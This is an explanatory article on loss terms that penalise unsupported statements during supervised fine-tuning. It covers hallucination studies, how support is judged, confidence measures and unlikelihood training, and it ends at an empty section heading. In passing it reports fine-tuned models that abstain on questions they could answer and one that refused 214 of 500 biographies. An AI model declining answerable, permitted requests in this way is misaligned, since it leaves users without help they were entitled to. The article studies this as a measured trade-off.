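# Grounding penalties in supervised fine-tuning: loss terms that discourage confident answers without evidence

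## Why ordinary fine-tuning rewards unsupported answers

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which small piece of text should come next. Developers usually train it in two stages: a long one on general text, then a shorter one on example requests with good answers. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. But when the example answers contain facts that the model did not learn in the first stage, the fine-tuned model tends to give more false answers. Researchers call a fluent statement that is false or unsupported a hallucination.

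One proposed remedy is a grounding penalty, an extra term in the training loss that lowers the probability of statements judged unsupported. Support is always judged against a reference, which may be the text in the prompt, an outside source, or the model's own prior knowledge. The argument for adding the penalty is that the ordinary fine-tuning loss does not account for any of these kinds of support.

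### From tokens to a training loss

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words; "Bergamo" might consist of "Berg" and "amo". At each position the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities always add up to one, so a gain for one token is a loss for others.

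In pre-training, the long first stage, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of each actual next token. SFT uses the same procedure on different data. Each example is a prompt and a target answer, and training raises the probability of each token in that answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for a single correct token reduces to −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 when p is 0.90 and 3.00 when p is 0.05. The loss for a whole answer is the sum of its token losses.

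The formula depends only on p. It has no term for whether a document supports the answer or whether the fact appeared in the pre-training text.

### A worked example

Suppose two training examples both ask where a person was born, and both have the target "Graz". The first prompt includes a short biography that names Graz. The second has no biography, and the pre-training text never mentioned the person. Suppose also that in both cases the model gives Graz a probability of 0.05 and spreads the rest over three other cities.

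The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit determines the direction and size of the training step. This derivative is p − 1 for the target and p for every other token, so training raises the target's logit and lowers the others. The last column of the table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1, as if training could change the logits directly.

| Candidate | Probability before | Derivative of the loss | Probability after |
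|---|---|---|---|
| Graz (target) | 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.17 |
| Vienna | 0.60 | +0.60 | 0.44 |
| Linz | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.26 |
| Salzburg | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.12 |

The table is the same for both examples. The probability of Graz more than triples whether or not the prompt contains the biography. Linz and Salzburg also gain a little, because Vienna loses so much. The push towards the unsupported Graz is nine and a half times as strong as the push towards a fact that the model already gets right with probability 0.90, where the derivative for the target is −0.10. *PRISM* (2026), a paper that modifies the SFT loss to reduce hallucination, similarly warns that imitating fixed targets can push a model towards confidently reproducing answers beyond its reliable knowledge.

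The equality holds only at the level of the logits. A training step changes parameters that many answers share, and the two examples may change them differently. With the biography in the prompt, the network can improve by learning to copy from the prompt, a skill it can reuse. Without the biography, it can only memorise the pairing or become more likely to name a city. Experiments are needed to determine which of these happens and how it affects other answers.

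### Training on facts the model does not know

An experiment of this kind needs a way to tell which facts a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised a method called SLiCK for this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to the pre-trained model under ten prompts, each with four worked examples. For every prompt they recorded the model's greedy answer, produced by always picking the most probable token, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. A fact is highly known if the greedy answer is right under all ten prompts, maybe known if it is right under some but not all, weakly known if only sampled answers are ever right, and unknown if no answer is right. In their question set, built from the Wikidata database, 36 per cent of the facts were unknown to the model.

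They then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, on training sets of equal size that differed in the share of unknown facts. The model had to answer test questions about other facts from memory, so wrong answers served as the measure of hallucination. Accuracy fell as the share of unknown facts rose. The model fitted unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the best point on a development set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had fitted few of the unknown facts, and removing them all from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, it had fitted everything, and the unknown facts clearly lowered accuracy.

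A regression over all these runs puts a size on the effect:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and fitted)

The equation accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Its two coefficients are nearly equal in size, so fitting an unknown fact lowers accuracy by about as much as fitting a known one raises it. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6 per cent of the highly known test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but 55.8 per cent after 50 passes. These results all come from a single model, a limitation that Gekhman and colleagues point out.

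*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design on open models, dropping the two middle categories to sharpen the contrast. The training set held 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and the test used other highly known facts held out of training. The main model was a small one, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first pass or two it learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 per cent. As the model began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell by about 15 points, to 78 per cent. In a parallel run without the unknown facts, accuracy stayed stable and ended at about 96 per cent, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, lost 11 to 12 points.

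Facts that a model holds less securely suffer more. On held-out questions in the "maybe known" category, the small model lost roughly 21 points.

Real fine-tuning data rarely consists of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions with answers. Held-out factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak, but only 2.6 points from the score of the model before fine-tuning. The test had 229 questions, so each question changes the result by 0.4 points. The direction of the effect matches the controlled experiment, but its size in ordinary instruction data is still poorly known.

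### What a model answers when it does not know

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model could answer the question before fine-tuning. Their figures therefore measure lost knowledge and leave out what most people mean by hallucination, where a model gives an invented answer about something it never learned.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples. They hypothesized that a network with no useful association between an unfamiliar question and its answer can still lower its loss by learning which answers unfamiliar examples tend to have. Suppose the correct options in a multiple-choice set are B half the time and C half the time whenever the question is unfamiliar. A model that spreads its probability evenly over A, B, C and D has a loss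 of −log 0.25, or 1.39, per question. A model that puts 0.5 on B and 0.5 on C has a loss of 0.69, without having learned any individual answer. Under cross-entropy, the "blind guess" with the lowest average loss always matches the distribution of target answers among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on this guess when later given an unfamiliar question.

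They ran this test on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The correct answers to familiar training questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while the correct answers to unfamiliar ones were all B or C. On familiar test questions, the model favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities drifted towards half B and half C. When the answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly too, the probabilities drifted towards an even spread instead.

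A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and compared three ways of labelling. When every target was the true answer, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the target for unfamiliar questions was "I don't know", it gave that reply instead. The third version had the same number of "I don't know" targets but did not tie them to unfamiliar questions, and the model's tendency to abstain no longer depended on whether it knew the answer. The "I don't know" targets therefore had to be on questions the model lacked knowledge for, and having the same number of them was not enough. This is a demanding requirement for any method that has to find such questions automatically.

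Gekhman and colleagues tried the same relabelling on a training set of half known and half unknown examples. Accuracy on the questions that the model chose to answer rose from 43.0 to 61.8 per cent at the early stopping point, and was still 61.8 per cent after 50 passes. But the model now answered only 58.7 per cent of the questions, so it got about 36 in every hundred right, down from 43. It had declined to answer some questions that it could have answered correctly.

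*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) finds a related pattern in long answers. The researchers took 2,079 training examples from a crowd-written set of conversations, split each answer into separate claims, and questioned the base model, Qwen 3 4B, repeatedly to see which claims it could recall. They built three versions of the data with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals. The factual claims that relied on the model's own knowledge were all known in one version, half known in another and all unknown in the third. After training, the models wrote biographies of 500 people, and an automatic checker compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia page. Among biographies the models did not refuse to write, the page supported 51.8 per cent of claims for the all-known version, 39.5 per cent for the half-known version and 39.1 per cent for the all-unknown version.

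Refusals make this gain harder to interpret. The all-known model declined 214 of the 500 biographies, against 13 and 4 for the other two, and it probably declined the obscure people on whom errors are most likely. It also made the fewest supported claims in total. Every version trained on the same number of refusals, so that number can't explain the difference in how often they declined. Kang's hypothesis offers a plausible explanation: in the all-known data, the only examples that went beyond the model's knowledge ended in a refusal, so refusal became the model's default when it lacked knowledge. In the other two data sets, many such examples ended in a confident claim. The half-known and all-unknown models scored almost the same, which suggests that a moderate share of unknown claims is enough to teach a model to answer confidently without knowledge. However, these results come from one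 model and one source data set, and the average number of claims per answer also differed between versions.

### Three explanations of the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for why learning that one unfamiliar place is in Greece can make a model wrong about another place it knew well.

Three accounts could explain why fine-tuning leads models to give unsupported answers. The imitation account is that every SFT example rewards giving an answer, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the knowledge. The capacity account is that new facts compete with old ones for limited room in the parameters. The interference account is that facts about similar things share internal representations, so updating one fact also changes related ones. The names in the new facts should matter a great deal under the interference account, but not under the other two, at least in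 their simple forms.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, learning the name-like places cut accuracy on real, held-out places by 39 points, while learning the codes cut it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 for names with two pieces replaced by code, 7.2 for names with one piece replaced, and 10.3 for fully name-like places. Accuracy fell more for the kinds of invented places that the base model represented internally as more similar to real cities.

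A simplified model of memory shows why similarity would have this effect. Let the vector k stand for the network's internal representation of a subject, and let u stand for the output direction of an answer. One cross-entropy step on a new fact j, with answer a, changes the score of any answer y for an old subject h by

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_j, k_h⟩

where η is the step size, ū is the average answer direction weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The middle factor is the same push that moved Graz upwards in the worked example. The last factor sets how much of that push reaches the old fact. Bergadena resembles Milan, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges Milan towards Greece. Kaplan and colleagues treat the formula as a guide to the order of effects rather than their exact size, because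 it holds the representations fixed during training.

The result is strong evidence against capacity as the explanation, since a million coded facts took up room and did little harm. It is also evidence against imitation as the main cause of lost knowledge, because training on the coded facts rewarded just as many unsupported answers. A more selective form of imitation could still explain the loss. A model might learn to guess about things that look like place names and treat codes as a separate kind of question. The test also covers only facts the model already knew, so it cannot rule out imitation as the cause of invented answers to questions beyond the model's knowledge. Kang and colleagues have more direct evidence on those questions.

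Gekhman and colleagues also found that training on unknown facts, such as where places are located, lowered accuracy on kinds of question absent from the training set, such as who founded an organisation. They took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without a basis in its knowledge. The estimated harm from unknown facts was smaller on these questions than on the kinds in the training set, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3, so both mechanisms may contribute.

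Interference may depend more on shared wording than on shared meaning. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used invented biographies so that they could fully control what the model had seen before. They confirmed that harm spreads from one type of fact to others, then varied the wording and the meaning of the test tasks separately. Tasks worded like the harmful training task suffered drops of 16.6 to 18.8 per cent, compared with 5.9 to 6.7 per cent for differently worded tasks. Matching the meaning made a difference of about two points at most. Kaplan and colleagues built their name-like places from pieces of real names, so in their experiment similarity in spelling and similarity in representation increase together.

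Models can also hallucinate when they know the relevant facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that models picked the wrong scientist from a description even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

How much a penalty on confidence should help depends on which explanation is right. If imitation is the cause, the penalty acts on it directly by removing the reward for answering without a basis. If capacity were the cause, the penalty would help only as far as it kept unsupported facts from taking up room. If interference is the cause, the penalty treats only part of the problem. It can weaken the push to learn a fact marked as unsupported, and so reduce the middle factor in the formula, but it doesn't change the overlap between old and new subjects. A new fact that a reliable document supports wouldn't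 be penalised and could still disturb neighbouring facts. Kaplan and colleagues' remedy targets that disturbance by keeping the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. On present evidence, a grounding penalty is more likely to reduce invented answers than to protect existing knowledge.

### The general form of the loss

A grounding penalty enters training by simple addition:

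total loss = SFT loss + λ × penalty

The developer chooses the penalty weight λ, and setting it to zero gives ordinary SFT. Other methods also add a weighted penalty to the SFT loss. Kaplan and colleagues use a weight of 1 for their remedy, and Dang and colleagues use a weight of 25 for a term that keeps the outputs of the network's attention layers near their original values. Both terms penalise change in the model rather than unsupported statements. The two weights are not directly comparable because the penalties are on different scales.

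The formula leaves the developer to choose which tokens to penalise, how quickly the penalty grows as the model becomes more confident, and how much weight to give it. Choosing the tokens requires judging which statements lack support. In the worked example, the ordinary loss pushes the logit of Graz up with a gradient of magnitude 0.95. A penalty with a smaller opposing gradient only slows the rise, while a larger one lowers the logit, even if Graz was wrongly judged to be unsupported.

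## What counts as a supported answer, and who decides

A developer has to choose a reference before labelling any training statement as supported or unsupported, because one reference can support a statement that another does not.

### Three reference points

Suppose a training answer about an invented engineer contains the sentence "Anna Huber was born in Graz". The prompt includes her obituary, which mentions that she studied in Graz but gives no birthplace. The city's register of births lists her, but the pre-training text had nothing about her.

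| Checked against | Verdict | Behaviour that the penalty would encourage |
|---|---|---|
| Text given to the model (the obituary) | Unsupported | Leaving out details that the document lacks |
| An outside source (the register) | Supported | None; ordinary SFT goes on raising the probability of "Graz" |
| The model's own prior knowledge | Unsupported | Holding back about people the model knows nothing about |

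Which problem the penalty can address depends on whether answers are checked against an outside source or against the model's own knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues took the facts their model didn't know from Wikidata, so a check against an outside source would have passed most of them, while a check against the model's knowledge would have flagged them. But the second check misses false claims that were often repeated in the pre-training text. The model reproduces these easily, so a training answer that repeats one isn't penalized.

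*HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, calls a statement that is inconsistent with the prompt an intrinsic hallucination and one that is inconsistent with the training data an extrinsic hallucination. It treats factual truth as a separate matter, so an outdated answer that matches the training data does not count as a hallucination. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) draws on the fact that checking an answer against the evidence a model was meant to use, unlike checking whether it is true, does not require an outside authority. The paper also notes that nobody has generally established whether pre-training data contains the answers to popular sets of quiz questions, so developers question the model and infer what it knows from its answers.

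### Hard cases

A summary of an article about Graz might add that the city is in Austria, which is true but not in the article. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries from ten language models, labels such additions "benign" to separate them from false or unfounded ones. Automatic judges have trouble with them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested FaithJudge, a method in which a language model checks a summary after seeing labelled summaries of the same article. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries. Training with such labels would penalise background knowledge in some answers but not in similar ones. The right label depends on the task, because a summary should stay within its article, while a user who attaches an article to a question may want more than the article contains.

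Sometimes the document is wrong. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct but contradicts the prompt, so a penalty based on the prompt would push the model towards 2001. A developer may want that from a model that reports what documents contain, but it is wrong for a model that answers factual questions.

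Checking against an outside source would reverse both verdicts, but the result would then depend on the date of the check. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) treat every label as valid only as of a stated date. They collected claims from language models' answers to 85 questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers to 46 per cent of the questions could change, for example when a company altered its policy. A loss term that relies on old labels could therefore penalise an answer that has since become true.

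Paraphrase, inference and common knowledge can make it hard to judge whether a document supports a statement, even when the document is right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,749 document-statement pairs from 14 existing tests of automatic fact-checkers. They judged 159 (9.1 per cent) ambiguous and found wrong labels on another 117 (6.7 per cent). In one ambiguous pair, a reader had to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are the same football club. In others, the verdict depended on whether a reader may assume that H₂O is water, or whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3.

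On a strict reading, all of these statements are unsupported because the document does not state them explicitly. Penalties based on that reading would train a model to copy. A better rule for most training data is that a statement is supported if a competent reader could conclude it from the document and everyday knowledge. The developer then has to define everyday knowledge, and annotators will still disagree about borderline cases.

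In the last case, one sentence builds on another. Suppose the answer about Huber continues, "She was therefore a Styrian by birth." Graz is in Styria, so the inference is sound, and the only fault is the unsupported birthplace. A checker given only the obituary will reject the sentence, while one that accepts the earlier sentence as context will pass it. *PRISM* raises a sentence's risk score to match that of any higher-scoring sentence it directly relies on.

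This rule stops one weak claim from being used to support the next, but it can also penalise valid reasoning. During SFT the model predicts each token given the earlier part of the target answer. Once the answer contains "born in Graz", "Styria" is the correct continuation, and a penalty on it discourages a valid inference. When the later sentence only draws an inference from the birthplace, it seems better to penalise the birthplace alone.

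### How developers make the labels

Most methods begin by splitting an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information. *FActScore* (2023) made this the basis of a widely used measure:

FActScore = number of atomic facts that a chosen source supports / number of atomic facts in the answer

The sentence "Anna Huber, who was born in Graz, designed the bridge in 1931" contains three claims: her birthplace, her design of the bridge, and the date. If the source supports only the two about the bridge, the score, which is the fraction of supported claims, is 0.67. The separate verdicts are more useful than the score for a grounding penalty, because a developer can use them to penalise the birthplace without penalising the claims about the bridge.

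Splitting sentences into statements takes some care, because many of the statements make no sense alone. Niwa and colleagues followed a procedure in which a language model divides each sentence, replaces pronouns with names, and restores times and causes that the division has cut off. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42 per cent of the statements they first collected, because a language model rated them ambiguous or impossible to verify. One began with "This" and didn't show what the word referred to.

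Splitting an answer into atomic facts can also hide an error in how those facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) gives the example of a paragraph that merges two people named Dick Hanley into one person who never existed. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100 per cent.

Having people check each fact is expensive. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators, and the answers averaged 11.3 claims. At that rate, labelling 10,000 training answers would cost roughly $850,000, so developers turn to automatic judges.

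**Entailment classifiers** estimate whether one text follows from another. A popular example, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from the company Vectara, scores how well a document supports a statement. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom work at Vectara, tested the 110-million-parameter version, HHEM-2.1-Open, on four sets of summaries with human labels. When they split the summaries into claims first, its balanced accuracy ranged from 60.9 to 73.2 per cent and averaged 67.1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsupported cases caught and the share of supported cases passed, so random guessing scores 50.

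HHEM also responds less to unsupported additions than to contradictions, according to *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024). This weakness matters because grounding penalties mainly target invented details. *PRISM* uses HHEM-2.1-Open as one of its measures of success, so part of its evaluation has the same weakness.

A general language model can also judge whether claims are supported, using documents found by a search. Niwa and colleagues had a model write a search query for each claim and kept only results from 1,397 approved web domains. Human annotators then labelled the claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Given the page the annotators had cited, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 matched the human label on 74.1 per cent of 1,738 claims, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on 74.6 per cent. A judge that always answered "supported" would have matched 53 per cent. Both companies have since released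 newer models, which may do better, and claims about online misinformation are probably harder to judge than typical training sentences.

Niwa and colleagues found that models scored much higher when the prompt included evidence. They report macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. With no documents, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60. With the exact passage that settled the matter, they scored 0.77 and 0.75. When they had to find that passage among up to ten pages, both scored about 0.70.

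Four smaller open models also changed their labels when they were given more context. LLM-jp-4 labelled 54 per cent of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the deciding passage. When the researchers added the original question and the full answer, the share rose to 93 per cent, even though the prompt told the model to judge the claim alone. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 changed much less. A developer who uses a small judge should therefore show it each claim without the surrounding answer.

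Other judges are too strict. *Peerify* (2026) tested automatic checks of claims from peer reviews of scientific papers. It includes a manual review of 150 errors from the part of the data where the correct labels were certain. In 83 of them, the judge had found the right passage but did not mark the claim as supported because the passage did not repeat a small detail word for word.

Faulty human labels explain part of the disagreement between judges and people. When Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels in their collection and removed the ambiguous pairs, the macro-F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that comparison, rose from 76 to 86 out of 100. Language models helped select the pairs for review, so the cleaned collection may somewhat overstate their accuracy.

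Even with a perfect judge, the developer would have to decide whether to penalise only refuted claims or all claims without support. Of the 1,738 claims in the Japanese data, the sources refuted 250 and left 559 unsettled, so the narrower penalty would cover 14 per cent of the claims and the broader one 47 per cent. The broader penalty fits the definition of a grounding penalty, but it also penalises true claims that the approved websites don't mention.

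**Repeated sampling.** *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) estimates a model's prior knowledge by repeated questioning, as SLiCK does, but with only five samples, each with different worked examples in the prompt:

knowledge score = number of correct samples / 5

A score of zero counts as not knowing the fact, though the paper acknowledges that a model can know a fact and still fail to produce it. A model can also score zero by chance. If it gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time, it will miss it in all five samples about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵).

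The rule for matching answers matters even more. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored zero on 40 per cent of the questions when only an exact match with the reference answer counted. When another language model judged whether the two answers meant the same, the share fell to 14 per cent. About a quarter of the questions therefore changed from unknown to at least partly known, though the model was the same. The language-model judge is more reliable, since it agreed with a human annotator on about 93 per cent of 500 answers to general questions, compared with 63 per cent for exact matching. For long answers, the developer must first turn each atomic fact into a question.

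### When most of the penalised facts are supported

Even a fairly accurate judge can produce a poor set of labels, because unsupported facts are usually a minority. The quality of the labels depends on the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of unsupported facts it flags, and its false-alarm rate, which is the share of supported facts it flags by mistake.

Tests of FaithJudge give realistic values for sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Tamber and colleagues found that it flagged 322 of 396 summaries with contradictory or unfounded content (81 per cent) and 27 of 203 summaries without any (13 per cent).

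Now suppose a training set contains 1,000 atomic facts, of which 10 per cent are unsupported. The judge flags 81 of the 100 unsupported facts. It also flags 13 per cent of the 900 supported ones, which is 117. The penalty therefore falls on 198 facts, and 59 per cent of them were in fact supported. In general, if u is the share of unsupported facts, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, then

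share of penalised facts that were supported = f(1 − u) / [f(1 − u) + s·u]

| Unsupported facts | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Penalised per 1,000 | Share of these that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 13% | 198 | 59% |
| 10% | 100% | 13% | 217 | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 5% | 126 | 36% |
| 10% | 81% | 1% | 90 | 10% |
| 30% | 81% | 13% | 334 | 27% |

A developer who can adjust the judge's threshold should accept more misses to reduce false alarms, at least when unsupported facts are rare. Reducing false alarms helps a great deal more than catching every unsupported fact, which barely helps.

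The rates in this example are for whole summaries rather than single facts, and the articles were ones on which earlier judges often disagreed. Both could make the false-alarm rate higher than it would be on ordinary training sentences. On the other hand, FaithJudge had nine labelled summaries of the same article as examples each time, which no developer has for new training data.

Labels can still be useful even if most of the facts they penalise are supported. The judge in the first row still penalises an unsupported fact about six times as often as a supported one. Random false alarms would mostly slow the learning of some good facts, but judges make particular kinds of mistakes. An over-strict judge, like those in *Peerify*, flags claims that depart from the source's wording, so the penalty would systematically discourage paraphrase.

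### What "confident" means

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least three ways. Token probability is the p in the training loss. Agreement is the share of repeated answers to the same prompt that support the same claim. Stated confidence is what the model writes about its own certainty, such as "I am sure" or "90 per cent".

These measures can give very different results. In *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B write long answers to factual prompts. They split the answers into claims and checked the claims with Google Search. They then tested whether token probabilities could separate 223 true claims from 223 false ones. They tried averages, the lowest values in each claim, and versions restricted to the names of people and things, but none did better than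 guessing.

Their explanation is that token probability reflects word choice as well as content. A model may divide probability between "born in Graz" and "a native of Graz" even when it gives almost none to any other city. The finding is not settled, because the earlier study that introduced SelfCheckGPT reported that token probabilities did correlate with truth. The link is better established for short answers, which can be worded in fewer ways.

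On a larger set of claims from the same model, Qin and colleagues compared other measures. Agreement with 20 further sampled answers distinguished true from false claims with a balanced accuracy of 69.1 per cent. Asking the model to state a probability reached only 53.4 per cent, and they suggest this was largely because the model gave high numbers to false claims too. Asking the model whether the claim was true and taking the probability of the token "True" reached 69.9 per cent. This method also uses a token probability, but for the model's verdict on the claim rather than for the claim's wording.

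A token penalty acts directly only on the probability of the tokens it covers. Suppose a model gives Graz a probability of 0.60, Vienna 0.20, and Linz and Salzburg 0.10 each. Two sampled answers will name the same city with probability 0.60² + 0.20² + 0.10² + 0.10², or 0.42. If a penalty lowers Graz to 0.40 and the other cities gain in proportion, agreement falls to about 0.30 as a side effect. Graz is still the most probable answer, so greedy decoding still produces it. If the sentence opens with "I am certain that", the probability of those words changes only if the developer penalises them too, or if the update to the shared parameters happens to affect them.

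## Penalising examples of unsupported statements

One way to lower the probability of unsupported statements is to include some in the training data, marked as things the model should not say. Researchers call these negative examples. A person can write them, a program can produce them by altering good answers, or a developer can collect the model's own mistakes. Training applies the ordinary SFT loss to the good answers and the penalty to the negative examples.

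### The unlikelihood loss

Most penalties of this kind go back to a loss designed to fix a different fault, repetition. Language models in 2019 often repeated a word or phrase until the text ended. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by giving each position in the text a candidate set of tokens for the model to avoid. The set contained every token that had already appeared, except the correct next one. Each candidate with probability p adds −log(1 − p) to the loss. This unlikelihood loss is zero when p is zero and grows without limit as p approaches one.

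It reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences in continuations of Wikipedia text from 44.2 to 28.3 per cent. A short further round of training, which penalised repeats in the model's own continuations, lowered the share to 5.8 per cent.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, turned the loss into a general tool:

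penalty = −Σ_t Σ_{c ∈ C_t} β(c) × log(1 − p(c | x, y_<t))

Here x is the prompt, y_<t is the answer up to position t, and C_t is the candidate set at that position. Li and colleagues add this penalty to the SFT loss with a mixing weight α, their name for the penalty weight λ. The scale β(c) lets the developer penalise some tokens more than others. For example, to curb overused words, they gave a word a larger β the more its frequency in the model's text exceeded its frequency in human text. A grounding penalty could use a larger β for statements with weaker evidence. When the negative example is a whole sentence, the candidate set at each position contains only the sentence's own token there.

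For one candidate with probability p and β = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is 1/(1 − p). Under the softmax, the derivative of p with respect to the candidate's own logit is p(1 − p). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is their product, p.

| Probability p of the penalised token | Loss −log(1 − p) | Rate 1/(1 − p) | Rate p(1 − p) | Derivative with respect to its logit |
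|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 0.09 | +0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 10.00 | 0.09 | +0.9 |

A positive derivative means that a training step lowers the logit. This effect is nine times as strong when p is 0.9 as when it is 0.1, so the penalty acts mainly on statements that the model is likely to make and has little effect on the rest. Reversing the sign of the ordinary loss would have the strongest effect on tokens that are already improbable, because its derivative is 1 − p. It would also keep lowering their logits indefinitely, because log p has no lower limit.

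For any other token i, the derivative is −p_i × p/(1 − p). Together, the other tokens receive a push equal and opposite to the one on the penalised token, split in proportion to their current probabilities, so the penalty alone does not steer the model towards the right answer.

When a penalised token competes with a correct target at the same position, ordinary SFT already pushes the penalised token down with a derivative equal to p, so a penalty with α = 1 only doubles that push. The penalty has more effect inside a false sentence, where ordinary training would supply no target.

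### Contradictions in conversation

Li and colleagues tested the loss on statements that conflict with what a speaker has already said. They used Dialogue NLI, a set of sentence pairs from conversations in which each speaker plays an assigned character. Crowdworkers had tagged each sentence with the fact it expresses, and these tags determine whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The training set held about 310,000 consistent or neutral pairs and 110,000 contradicting ones. The model was small, with eight encoder and eight decoder layers, and had been pre-trained on Reddit discussions. They trained it with the ordinary loss on the consistent and neutral replies and the unlikelihood loss on every token of the contradicting replies.

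Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Its inverse is the typical probability the model gives each token, so a perplexity of 12.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.08. They also counted how often the model gave an acceptable reply a lower perplexity than a contradicting one. They ran the test once with a single sentence as the prompt and once with a full conversation.

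| | Single sentence, ordinary training | Single sentence, with penalty | Full conversation, ordinary training | Full conversation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Perplexity** | | | | |
| Contradicting replies | 12.5 | 248.9 | 35.9 | 63.5 |
| Neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 | 45.1 | 40.3 |
| Consistent, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | – | – |
| Consistent, matched by tags only | 17.5 | 26.6 | 23.3 | 21.5 |
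| Ordinary conversation | 11.4 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| **Preferred to a contradiction** | | | | |
| Neutral replies | 18% | 78% | 36.8% | 69.8% |
| Consistent, from the same conversation | 72% | 96% | – | – |
| Consistent, matched by tags only | 41% | 85% | 66.5% | 89.0% |

Before the penalty, the model preferred a neutral reply to a contradicting one only 18 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to shared wording, since a contradiction usually repeats most of the sentence it contradicts. With the penalty, the typical token probability in contradicting replies to a single sentence dropped from 0.08 to 0.004, while ordinary conversation became only slightly less predictable.

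Individual cases show that the model learned to take account of what a speaker had said, rather than just to avoid certain phrases. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker had said they did. The model did less well with a wrong number. When a speaker had mentioned 12 years in real estate, the perplexity of a reply that said fifteen years rose only from 3.1 to 17.6.

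The effect was much weaker in full conversations, which are closer to real use. There the perplexity of contradictions rose by a factor of 1.8, compared with 20 after a single sentence. The comparison model had been trained only on Reddit and ordinary conversations, so some of the improvement may come from the additional consistent pairs rather than the penalty. The experiment also scored ready-made replies and did not count contradictions in text the model wrote itself.

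Li and colleagues trained the model to produce neutral replies, which have no support in the earlier text. This suits small talk, where people often add new facts about themselves. A grounding penalty that used the prompt as its reference would have to treat many of these replies as negative examples. The results therefore support penalising statements that the reference contradicts, but they don't show whether the loss works as well on invented details that the reference doesn't mention.

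### The credit problem

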